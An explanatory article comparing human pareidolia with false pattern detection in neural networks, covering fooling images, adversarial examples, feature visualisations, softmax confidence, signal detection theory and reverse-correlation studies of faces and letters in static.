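# False Pattern Detection in Neural Networks and in Human Perception

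## What does it mean to see a pattern that is not there?

False pattern detection means reporting a pattern, such as a face or an animal, in something that does not contain it. People do it when they see faces in clouds, wood grain and electrical outlets, which psychologists call pareidolia. Artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples, do something that looks similar when they assign a label with high confidence to an image of noise. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers study these errors partly to learn how recognition works, and partly because people rely on networks' labels and on the pictures that researchers make to explain them.

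In a photograph of an electrical outlet, the slots can look like eyes and the round hole like a mouth. People who see such a face still know that no one is there, as Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) observe in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced an image resembling television static that a network labelled a lion with near certainty, though no person looking at it would guess "lion". Whether seeing the face and labelling the static a lion are the same mistake depends on how each image came about, who decides that it holds no face or lion, and what the observer then concludes.

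### Scores and confidence

An image classifier takes in an image as a long list of numbers, one or more per pixel, and gives back one label from a fixed list. In between, it combines those numbers using a large set of adjustable values, its weights. The last step produces a score for every label (the technical name is a logit), which can be any number, positive or negative. Most classifiers then apply a function named softmax, which turns the scores into something that reads like a set of percentages:

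pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score for label i and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier assigns to it. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives an image a score of 4 for "lion", 1 for "school bus" and 0 for "teapot". The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives 93.6% for lion, 4.7% for school bus and 1.7% for teapot. The classifier's label is "lion" and its confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the label it chose, is 93.6%.

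Only the gaps between the scores matter in this calculation. Subtracting 10 from all three gives −6, −9 and −10, and the confidence is still 93.6%. Leaving the lion's score at 4 and lowering both of the others to −6 raises the confidence to 99.99%. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on making pictures of what networks respond to, suggests reading a score as the evidence for a label, and warns that the easiest way to raise a label's probability is often to make the alternatives less likely. So a confidence of 99.99% means that the score for "lion" is far above the others, which could be true of an image that looks very little like a lion.

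The competing labels also have to come from the list. Softmax treats every image as a member of one of the known classes and makes their probabilities sum to one. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls this the closed world assumption. Given an image of static, the three-label classifier will still divide 100% between lion, school bus and teapot. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) proposes one alternative to softmax, which lets the probabilities of the known labels sum to less than one and leaves the rest for "unknown".

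Even on ordinary photographs, a classifier's confidence may not match how often it is right. A calibrated classifier would be correct on about 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that networks are often overconfident and describes a standard fix, temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number before softmax. Dividing the scores in the example by 2 lowers the confidence for "lion" from 93.6% to 73.6% without changing the label. But engineers choose that number using held-out images of the familiar kind, and according to *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), networks can still give confident outputs for unfamiliar inputs after temperature scaling.

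### Changing the image instead of the network

During training, the images stay fixed while a computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the network's error, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains how researchers can reverse this by freezing the weights and altering the image.

Gradient ascent on the input changes an image step by step to raise a classifier's score for a label such as "lion", and it doesn't require the image to look like a lion at any point. For example, if an image has only two pixels, of brightness a and b, and the "lion" score is 3a − 2b, then brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening the second lowers it. The list of these effects, (3, −2), is the gradient of the score with respect to the image. Moving a tenth of the way along the gradient adds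 0.3 to a and takes 0.2 from b, which raises the score by 1.3. In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the computer recalculates it after every step, often for hundreds of thousands of pixel values at once.

The image a search produces depends on its starting point and its target. Someone can start from a photograph and change it in small steps towards a wrong label, or start from noise and aim for a label. They can also look for an image that strongly activates a single unit deep inside the network. These choices account for much of the difference between the kinds of image below.

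### Inductive bias

A network's or a person's experience never fully settles how to respond to a new input, such as static or an outlet. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* A learner is told only that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid, and has to guess another valid string. Different guesses can fit this evidence perfectly. One learner offers "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line. Another offers "3,4 -> 3", thinking that valid strings probably reuse the characters already shown.

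*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the idea of inductive bias to Mitchell, who defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples. Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice or error, and a learner without any could not generalise.

Some biases are hard limits, while others are only preferences. The structure of a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, is a hard limit that makes it treat a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in the frame. To illustrate a preference, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, imagines fitting a curve to points on a straight line. Many wiggly curves pass through every point, but a learner penalised for each added wiggle will settle on the line, and can still fit a bend if it appears in later data. People have such preferences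 too. Griffiths and colleagues mention babies' apparent bias towards recognising and tracking objects.

Static is about as unlike a network's training photographs as an image can be, so those photographs do little to determine the network's answer. The answer presumably depends mostly on the bias.

### The four phenomena

Pareidolia is the perception of a meaningful pattern, often a face, in an object or in noise that does not contain it. *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain* (Wardle, Taubert and colleagues, 2020) describes face pareidolia as a natural error of the face-detection system. The term covers both ambiguous stimuli, such as clouds, and easily recognised objects, such as electrical outlets. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* defines pareidolia through nebulous stimuli, but then includes recognisable objects that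 look like faces.

A fooling image is one that people cannot recognise but a network labels with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues coined the term, and the static lion is one of their examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) connects fooling images to an older idea, the "rubbish class" of degenerate inputs that a person would put in none of the available categories. A confident label on such an input is a false positive. Signal detection theory calls this a false alarm, meaning a report of a signal where there is none.

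An adversarial example is a normal input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They defined the task as finding the smallest change r to an image x that makes the classifier give x + r a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. In the best-known case, from Goodfellow and colleagues, a network labels a panda correctly and then labels an almost identical picture a gibbon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that the two pictures in such a pair can look the same to the human eye. Because the altered picture still shows a panda, the network makes two errors at once, missing the panda and reporting a gibbon.

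A feature visualisation is an image that researchers optimise to strongly activate a chosen part of a network, to show what that part responds to. The target may be an output score, a single internal unit or a whole layer. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, describes the typical result of plain gradient ascent as fine-grained noise that looks like nothing yet activates the unit strongly. Researchers therefore add regularisation, extra constraints that favour smoother or more natural-looking images.

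Without those constraints, the same image could be a feature visualisation of the "lion" output or a fooling image for "lion". The difference is mostly in what the maker wanted the image for. Nguyen and colleagues made some of their fooling images by adapting a visualisation method.

### Three questions about each

| | Did the image arise by chance or by a search? | What fixes the truth? | Does the observer keep the reading apart from belief? |
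|---|---|---|---|
| Pareidolia in an object | By chance, though people pick out the best cases | The physical object | Usually |
| Fooling image | Usually by a search; for some networks random noise is enough | Human judgment that nothing is recognisable | A single label cannot express the difference |
| Adversarial example | By a search | The label people gave the original | A single label cannot express the difference |
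| Feature visualisation | By a search for strong activation, within limits that people choose | For a claim about a unit, how the unit responds to other images | The reader's interpretation is itself a belief about the network |

False patterns found by chance support different conclusions from those found by deliberate search. If a person reports faces in, say, five out of a hundred electrical outlets, none of them designed to deceive, that rate describes how the person responds to ordinary objects. A successful search for an image that misleads a network shows only that at least one such image exists among an astronomically large number of possible images. Comparing a person's rate with a network's worst case would make the network look bad however good it was.

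Deliberate search does not cleanly separate the human cases from the network ones. Someone who collects photographs of face-like objects is also searching, though only weakly and among things that already exist. Visual illusions involve more effort, since people craft them by hand to mislead other people. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares them directly with adversarial examples, which an algorithm generates. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that fooling images often need no elaborate search, because some classifiers confidently label random noise. They allow that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, may be harder to fool this way.

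The search seems to be essential for adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues pictured them as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. Goodfellow and colleagues think instead that the misleading regions are broad, but that the change still has to point in the right direction, and that random changes mostly cancel out.

No one has run the same kind of search on people. Gradient ascent requires access to the observer's internal parameters, and Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that no one has such access to a brain. This may explain some of people's apparent resistance.

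The truth is easiest to establish for the electrical outlet, because anyone can unscrew it and find wires. A person who says "that looks like a face" is still right, because the outlet does have the arrangement of two eyes above a mouth. They would be mistaken to think that the arrangement belongs to a living thing.

A fooling image has no physical object behind it that someone could inspect to check what it shows. We say a patch of static contains no lion because people cannot find one. This makes human judgment the standard, so people cannot be wrong by definition. Their judgment can also change. Nguyen and colleagues report that some of their images become recognisable once a person knows the label. The definition doesn't settle whether an image is still a fooling image if people can see the starfish in it after a hint, so a study that compares people with networks has to decide this before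 it counts anyone's errors.

Elsayed and colleagues count an answer to an adversarial example as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave the original, unaltered image. They assume that a small change does not alter the true class, but admit that the true class of an altered image is philosophically awkward, since the image no longer depicts a real scene. They also insist that the definition of "adversarial" should not mention human disagreement, because if it meant "people answer differently", then by definition nobody could make an adversarial example for people. Wiyatno and colleagues, by contrast, define an adversarial example as an input that misleads a model "despite resembling a valid input to a human". That definition works for engineering, but it would rule out some of the comparisons between people and networks before anyone ran them.

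Belief is where the outlet and the static lion seem furthest apart. Wardle and colleagues point out that people perceive an illusory face as a face and as an object together. A person can therefore say "it looks like a face, but it's an outlet". (Not always, of course. Someone who glimpses a face in a dark window may be frightened before knowing better.)

The output of a softmax classifier can't express that an outlet looks like a face but isn't one. Softmax treats the labels as exclusive alternatives, so an output of 60% "face" and 40% "outlet" expresses doubt about which label applies, while a person looking at the outlet has no doubt that it is an outlet. Chen and colleagues make the related point that when a model must answer with one category word, that word has to convey both the resemblance and the judgment about whether a person is present.

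A classifier that outputs only one label cannot report both "face" and "outlet", so its label does not prove that the network is convinced of anything. A classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each label could report both. The single label also does not show whether a given network distinguishes the two internally.

### Who misperceives a feature visualisation?

A feature visualisation has two observers, while the other three cases have one each. The network responds to the image and a person then interprets it, so "misperception" could refer to the network's response or the person's interpretation.

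*Feature Visualization* shows a unit that a reader could mistake for a dog-head detector, though it apparently responds mostly to fur. One optimised picture for the unit seems to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Other pictures for the same unit, which the researchers optimised to differ from one another, include some without eyes. The photographs that activate the unit include one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

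It is hard to say that the inner unit made an error. An output for "lion" is supposed to be high for lions, so a high value on static is a false alarm, but nobody specified what the inner unit should detect. It responds strongly to the optimised picture because researchers built the picture to have that effect, and calling the response an error assumes that the unit was supposed to detect dogs.

The reader could be mistaken in different ways. The picture may contain eyes, and the reader may have drawn the wrong conclusion about the unit from them. It may contain only dark blotches, in which case the eyes are ordinary pareidolia. Or the method may have put the eyes there. *Feature Visualization* warns that the pressure to make pictures differ can itself produce unrelated details, including eyes, and that when researchers use a learned model of natural images as the constraint, it may be unclear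 which parts of the result came from the network.

Regularisation makes this worse in one respect. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) observes that people introduce these constraints because the plain method's output looks noisy. They adjust the search until its results look better to people. That may well bring out something real about the network, but it also selects for pictures in which people can find a pattern.

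Knowing that a feature visualisation is artificial gives little protection against misreading it. Someone who sees a face in an electrical outlet can check that impression against the knowledge that it is an outlet. Someone reading a feature visualisation usually has no independent knowledge of the unit, which is why they wanted the picture. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) lists what researchers have hoped these images can do, including help answer "what the network detects". Checking such an answer requires measuring how the unit responds to other images and, separately, finding out what readers take the picture to mean. A high activation on the picture itself does not show that their interpretation is right, because meaningless noise can also produce a high activation.

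## How does signal detection theory describe a false alarm?

Suppose someone looks at 100 patches of static and reports a face in 20 of them. These 20 false alarms may mean that the person is bad at telling faces from static, or that they are good at it but say "face" whenever they are in doubt. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions on uncertain evidence, separates these possibilities by also counting how often the person reports a face when one is present.

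### Two bell curves and a threshold

An observer sees a series of images and judges whether each one contains a face, answering "yes" or "no". Images with a face are signal trials, and images without one are noise trials. "Noise" here means only that the signal is absent, so a sharp photograph of a teapot is a noise trial. A "yes" is a hit on a signal trial and a false alarm on a noise trial. A "no" is a miss on a signal trial and a correct rejection on a noise trial. The hit rate H is the share of signal trials that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of noise trials that get one.

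Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, give a plain account of the model behind these counts. Each image provides some amount of evidence, which the model treats as a single number, and the observer says "yes" when that number exceeds a criterion. The evidence varies from trial to trial. In the simplest version, the equal-variance model, it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on both kinds of trial. The curve for noise is centred at −d′/2 and the curve for signal at +d′/2, so the sensitivity d′ is the distance between them. The criterion c is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the model to memory for earlier items, writes out the resulting rates:

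H = Φ(d′/2 − c)  and  F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If z is the inverse of Φ, researchers can work backwards from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Suppose an observer says "yes" to 90% of the images with faces and 20% of those without. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 2.12 and c is −0.22. The negative c means the observer leans slightly toward saying "yes". If the same observer becomes more cautious and c rises to +0.5, H falls to 0.71 and F to 0.06. That removes more than two thirds of the false alarms, but the observer is no better at telling faces from static and now misses 29 faces in 100 instead of 10.

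*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) converts d′ into accuracy. Averaged over signal and noise trials, an observer with no bias is right 69% of the time at a d′ of 1, 84% at 2 and 93% at 3. At a d′ of 0, the observer is guessing. A negative d′ means that the observer says "yes" more often when the signal is absent than when it is present.

Skinner and Giesbrecht study why people who watch for rare events over a long period detect fewer of them as time passes. Researchers have often attributed this decline to failing attention, but a stricter criterion would also lower the hit rate, H, so H alone can mislead. False alarms can distinguish the two explanations, because they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the criterion gets stricter. If there were hardly any false alarms to begin with, though, they cannot drop much further, and the two explanations become hard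 to tell apart.

Plotting H against F as the criterion moves from very strict to very lax traces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Every point on the curve has the same d′. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen signal trial provides more evidence than a randomly chosen noise trial. In the equal-variance model, this area equals Φ(d′/√2), which is 93% for a d′ of 2.12.

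### Where should the criterion be?

The best criterion depends on how common the signal is and what each error costs. At any level of evidence x, dividing the height of the signal curve by the height of the noise curve gives the likelihood ratio:

exp(−(x − d′/2)²/2) / exp(−(x + d′/2)²/2) = exp(d′x)

A ratio of 3 means that this much evidence is three times as likely on a signal trial as on a noise trial. To keep the average cost as low as possible, the observer should say "yes" when

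P(signal) × exp(d′x) × cost of a miss > P(noise) × cost of a false alarm

where each cost is what the observer loses compared with answering correctly. The best criterion is the value of x at which the two sides are equal:

c = ln[ (P(noise) / P(signal)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ] / d′

If one scene in 100 contains a threat and missing it does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the expression in square brackets is 99 × 1/1,000, or 0.099, and its logarithm is −2.31. For the observer with a d′ of 2.12, the best criterion is −1.09. This gives an F of 0.51, so the observer would be right to raise an alarm for about half of all empty scenes.

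| Criterion (d′ = 2.12) | H | F | When it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.09 | 0.98 | 0.51 | Threat in 1 scene in 100, a miss 1,000 times as costly |
| −0.22 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Threat in half of scenes, a miss 1.6 times as costly |
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | Threat in half of scenes, equal costs |
| +0.5 | 0.71 | 0.06 | Threat in half of scenes, a false alarm 2.9 times as costly |
| +2.16 | 0.14 | 0.0006 | Threat in 1 scene in 100, equal costs |

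Under the costs in the first row, an observer with a criterion of zero who views 10,000 scenes, 100 of them containing threats, would miss about 14 threats and raise about 1,430 false alarms. The total cost would be about 15,800, counting each false alarm as 1. Moving the criterion to −1.09 increases false alarms to about 5,060 but reduces misses to fewer than two, and the total cost falls to about 6,600. About 98% of the alarms at this criterion are false. This percentage is easy to confuse with F, which is the share of empty scenes that trigger an alarm.

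### Did evolution favour false alarms?

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) uses the same reasoning to explain human biases. According to its error management theory, if one kind of error harmed our ancestors more than the other over many generations, natural selection should have favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful error. In one example, an animal meets nine sticks for every snake and wastes one unit of energy when it flees from a stick. If failing to notice a snake does 50 units of harm, the animal should flee even when a stick is over five times as likely as a snake to produce the evidence it has.

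Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with false alarms from a smoke detector to avoid the much greater harm of a missed fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and always works, while an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000 calories, so fleeing is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms. Strictly, that figure applies only to noises right at the threshold, since people will also flee from noises that suggest a lion more strongly, and fewer of those responses will be false alarms.

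*Religion and Morality* describes a proposal from the psychology of religion that people have a "hyperactive agency detection device" because mistaking a predator for a rustling tree was worse than the reverse. Pareidolia, such as seeing faces in the clouds, would be a by-product.

The formula shows that a high false-alarm rate is sensible in some conditions but not all. Haselton and Nettle point out that when snakes are rare and not very dangerous, the best policy is a bias against seeing them. With nine sticks to a snake, the formula favours false alarms only if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Explaining faces in clouds this way requires estimates of how often a face-like shape was a real threat to our ancestors and how much harm each error did, and these are hard to get. The harm may also have varied from one alarm to the next. *The evolution of eavesdropping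 on heterospecific alarm calls* notes that the standard model gives each outcome a fixed effect on lifetime fitness, and instead considers what happens when an animal's energy reserves run down. An animal that has already fled five times in a day may not have enough energy to flee again.

McKay and Efferson (2010) argue in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that biased behaviour need not come from biased belief, which I think is a deeper objection. They give the example of a film star who approaches every woman he meets, although he knows that only 2% will be receptive, because a missed opportunity is much worse for him than a slap in the face. He doesn't need a false belief to act this way. In the same way, a person can jump back from a stick without believing, or seeing, that it is a snake. If error management is only this, it is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. The theory can explain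 distorted beliefs only if something limits people's ability to form accurate ones. Johnson et al. (2013) defend the theory on roughly this ground, arguing that biases are the best way to manage errors under cognitive and evolutionary constraints.

Experiments so far provide little evidence for a hyperactive agency detector. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, found that people made the less costly error more often when the costs of errors were unequal. A prompt meant to activate hyperactive agency detection had no detectable effect on their choices, although the prompt may have failed to activate it.

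Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, tested perception more directly. They showed 74 people short animations in which 12 moving dots, hidden among 24 to 192 extra dots, either formed a walking person or were scrambled. A walker was present half the time, but the researchers told one group to expect one in 75% of the animations and the other group to expect one in 25%. As the researchers added dots, people on the whole became more reluctant to report a walker, whereas a device that over-detects people when the input is poor should have the opposite effect. (Missing a walker had no bad consequences, so a defender could say that the experiment never engaged the device.) The group that expected more walkers said "yes" more readily, and the gap between the groups was widest with the most dots. The formula predicts this widening. If misses and false alarms are equally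 bad, these expectations put the best criteria at −1.10/d′ and +1.10/d′, which move apart as d′ shrinks.

Some false alarms may therefore reflect what people expect to see in a place rather than a permanent bias. Neither account fits the example of a face in an electrical outlet very well, since a person who sees the face in good light knows the object is an outlet.

### What carries over to a network

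A network's score for a label can serve as the evidence. Someone could count the answer as "yes" whenever the "lion" score exceeds 3, measure H on photographs of lions and F on another set of images, and then vary the threshold to trace an ROC curve. This doesn't require the network to perceive anything. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the theory to language models answering trivia questions and describes the mapping as "functional, not literal".

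An ordinary classifier has no such threshold and cannot answer "none of these", so it assigns one of its labels to every patch of static, even if its scores separate lions from static well. A person who can answer "no" is therefore doing a different task from the classifier.

Instructions can strongly affect how often a model declines to answer. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked vision-language models, which take in both images and text, where photographs had been taken. When the instructions allowed "unknown", 43.6% of responses declined to name a building, compared with 1.6% when the instructions ruled it out. A researcher can add a similar option to a classifier by treating any label below, say, 99% confidence as "unknown". This cut-off works as a criterion, but the researcher chooses it, and a different choice would give a different number of false alarms from the same network.

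Confidence differs from d′ and c because it belongs to a single answer, while they describe a pattern over many trials. Temperature scaling changes a classifier's confidence but none of its labels, so H and F stay the same, and so do d′ and c. In a classifier with two labels, adding 2 to the "lion" score on every image changes c but not d′. Good calibration does not guarantee sensitivity. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

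Cacioli tested whether temperature works as a criterion in language models. Temperature rescales the scores as before, but these models also pick their words at random according to the resulting probabilities. Cacioli used the model's average log-probability for its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right. Raising the temperature made the criterion less lax, as expected, but also increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15. Accuracy also fell, in one model from 59.2% to 33.6%. Temperature changes which answers the model gives, so it changes the trials as well as the criterion.

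### Separating sensitivity from criterion in AI models

Research from 2026 found that the differences in d′ and c between people and AI models can vary considerably. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same portraits that 1,667 adults had judged as real or AI-generated. With AI portraits counted as the signal, adults in their twenties had a d′ of about 2.4. Two models released in July 2026 scored higher, GPT-5.6 Sol at 3.13 and Claude Fable 5 at 3.41.

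Claude Fable 5 nevertheless scored only 88.6% on balanced accuracy, which gives real and AI portraits equal weight, about the same as the 88.5% scored by adults in their twenties. Its criterion was −0.97, and it caught all 132 AI portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. With the same d′ and a criterion of zero, its balanced accuracy would be about 96% under the equal-variance model. Across all 19 models, the criterion ranged from −1.10 to +1.45, while the average for every human age group was near zero.

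I would be careful with that last contrast, because the human figures are averages over many people, so the biases of a suspicious person and a trusting one can cancel out, while each model counts as a single observer. The d′ of 3.41 also depends on a conventional correction for perfect hit rates, which would otherwise make d′ infinite. Researchers usually add half a "yes" to the count and one to the number of trials, which turns 132 out of 132 into 132.5 out of 133. With more portraits and still no misses, the estimate would have been higher.

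In other tasks, a model flags too few cases. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, studied a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. It flagged only 27.0% of the unsafe buildings and none of the others, giving a d′ of 1.52 and a c of +1.35. Zhou then found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with fear in unrelated pictures, and added it while the model assessed buildings. The model then flagged 75.7% of the unsafe buildings, but the reported values imply that it also raised about ten false alarms among the 28 buildings that were not unsafe. Because c fell by 1.52 and d′ fell by 0.49, the model had become more likely to flag any building but no better at detecting damage. That may well be a good trade after an earthquake.

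A correction for false alarms can also be mostly a change of criterion. LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model, tends to say "yes" when asked whether an object is in a picture. *CAST* (2026) repeats an earlier explanation, that the model's training instructions mostly had positive answers, and proposes a fix that directs the model's attention. On 1,500 questions about absent objects, the fix cut false alarms from 274 to 120. On 1,500 questions about objects that were present, hits fell from 1,360 to 1,277. These counts give a rise in d′ from 2.23 to 2.45 and in c from −0.21 to +0.18. The model became somewhat more sensitive, but its slight bias towards "yes" also changed to an almost equal bias towards "no".

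The criterion c reflects every reason for preferring an answer, including a preference for a particular word. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Most models were reluctant to say "yes". The researchers then reversed the question, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" now favored using it. In four of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". The other twelve were still cautious after the researchers accounted for this preference. *Represented but misread* (2026) similarly reports that when language models judged whether a text was written by AI, their answers often depended on the order of the options. A person could also say "yes" to static because of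 the word itself or the order of the options.

### When someone chooses the noise

These values all depend on which noise trials the researchers used. Zhang and Wang also asked five models whether a photograph had been taken within 150 metres of a named place. They kept the true claims the same and varied how far away the false locations were. For the models together, d′ was 0.33 when the false location was 150 to 300 metres from the camera and 1.20 when it was three to six kilometres away. For the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, d′ rose from 0.68 to 2.36.

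The criterion for the five models together appeared to move as well, from −0.36 to +0.08, although the hit rate was the same throughout. The models need not have become any stricter. Since c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, it changes when the noise curve moves, even if the observer's threshold stays put. Confidence was no help in spotting the errors, because 83.8% of the false acceptances came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. (Claude Opus 5 was an exception, at 9.8%.)

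The equal-variance assumption can also fail. Cacioli found that the evidence from language models varied more on signal trials than on noise trials in all 42 conditions. In the two models trained to follow instructions, the variances were more unequal than is typical for human memory. When the curves have different widths, z(H) − z(F) changes as the criterion moves. Two observers with the same curves could then seem to differ in sensitivity only because one is more cautious.

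Deliberate search causes a more serious problem. The theory assumes that noise trials come from a fixed distribution, while someone making a fooling image looks for the noise that provides the most evidence. Suppose a network says "lion" to one patch of random static in a million and to 90% of real lions. Its d′ is about 6, far higher than anything in the studies above. In ten million independent tries, the chance of at least one false alarm is

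1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

and the expected number is ten. The search will almost certainly succeed, and the network's d′ against random static will still be about 6.

The highest-scoring noise image may also provide more evidence than a real signal does. For the observer with a d′ of 2.12, the best of ten million noise images should lie about 5.2 standard deviations above the noise average, higher than roughly 99.9% of genuine signals. This estimate assumes that the bell curve holds far into its tail, which may well be wrong, but it suggests why a fooling image can score higher than a photograph of a lion.

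Gradient ascent finds false alarms more effectively than independent tries do, so its success is even weaker evidence of the false-alarm rate F for random static, which could be one in ten or one in a billion. Measuring F requires drawing static at random and counting the false alarms. People also have far fewer chances than networks to make a false alarm. At one image a second, a person would need almost four months without sleep to look at ten million patches of static.

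## What do people and networks find in pure noise?

A computer makes white noise by choosing the brightness of each pixel at random, independently of its neighbours. The images look like television static and contain no letters, faces or objects, apart from faint resemblances that arise by chance. If an observer finds the same thing in thousands of them, most of that consistency must come from the observer. Psychologists have tested people with such images for decades, and in 2026 researchers ran a version of the test on networks trained without labels.

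### Letters and faces in static

In *Superstitious perceptions reveal properties of internal representations* (2003), Gosselin and Schyns asked people to look for the letter S in images that contained only noise. Each person judged 20,000 images. The researchers recovered a picture of an S for every participant from the "yes" and "no" answers alone, as Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2023) recount in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*.

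*Seeing Jesus in toast* (Liu et al., 2014) studied illusory faces and letters. Its 20 participants began with faces that were easy to see in the noise, went on to faint ones, and finished with images that contained none. The researchers told them that half of these last images contained a face. Participants reported faces in 34% of them and, in a separate task, letters in 38%.

Liu and colleagues also found that illusory faces activated parts of the brain that respond selectively to real ones. Cropper, McCauley and colleagues (2020) review such work in *Flowers in the Attic* and point to the right fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain. However, Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020) report in *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* that only four of nine people showed the effect in a later study with a similar design. Imagining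 something can also activate visual areas, so the activity doesn't prove that people saw a face rather than imagined one.

The 34% figure depends heavily on the circumstances. In *No common factor for illusory percepts* (2023), Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues showed the same images to 82 people but told them only that the last set would be the hardest. The average false-alarm rate was 10%, and almost a third of the participants reported nothing. Lhotka and colleagues suspect that people who expect faces in half of the images feel some pressure to report them.

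Salge and colleagues tested this by telling 42 people that about half of the images would contain faces, and telling another 37 to say "yes" only if they thought a face had appeared. The second group reported fewer faces, but this was weak evidence that the instructions mattered, because the data were only 1.7 times as likely if they did as if they did not. The instructions may therefore explain only part of the gap between 34% and 10%. People also differ greatly under identical instructions. In an earlier study of 16 people, the share of noise images that drew a "yes" ranged from about 8% to more than 50%.

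### How a classification image recovers a template

Gosselin and Schyns recovered the S by reverse correlation, which means working backwards from an observer's answers to the features that produced them. In the usual model, which Roop and colleagues set out, an observer compares every image with a fixed template. The template assigns each pixel a weight, positive where the observer wants it bright and negative where the observer wants it dark. The observer multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, sums the results and some random internal noise, and says "yes" if the total exceeds a criterion.

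The researcher averages the images that received a "yes", averages those that received a "no", and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is the classification image.

Suppose an image has three pixels, A, B and C, and each is either bright (+1) or dark (−1). The observer looks for A bright and B dark and ignores C, so the template is (1, −1, 0) and the total is A − B. If the observer says "yes" only when the total is above zero, every "yes" image has A bright and B dark, while C is bright half the time, so the average "yes" image is (1, −1, 0). Among the remaining images, A is dark twice as often as it is bright, and B is bright twice as often as it is dark, so the average is (−1/3, 1/3, 0). Subtracting this from the "yes" average gives (4/3, −4/3, 0), which is the template multiplied by 4/3.

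With real noise, the same thing happens pixel by pixel. A pixel that the observer ignores has the same average brightness in the "yes" and "no" images, so it cancels, while a pixel with a large weight affects many decisions and leaves a large difference. A stricter criterion or more internal noise changes the strength of the picture but not its shape, so two people with the same template and different false-alarm rates should produce the same S.

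There is also a general formula that does not assume a template. If the pixels follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance σ², and p(n) is the probability that the observer says "yes" to the noise image n, then

classification image = σ² × (average of ∇p(n) over all noise images) / [P(1 − P)]

where P is the overall share of "yes" answers and ∇p(n) is the gradient of p(n) with respect to the image. Reverse correlation therefore estimates a person's gradient, averaged over static, from the answers alone.

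If an observer matches images linearly to one template, the gradient points along the template at every image, and the average preserves it. For other observers, the classification image can be blank even when their rule is consistent. For example, if someone looking at the three-pixel images says "yes" whenever A and B differ, half of their "yes" images have A bright and B dark, the other half have the reverse, and the average is (0, 0, 0). A similar problem arises when a person accepts a face of any size, anywhere in the image, because the eyes from one trial fall on the cheeks from another.

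### Why so many trials?

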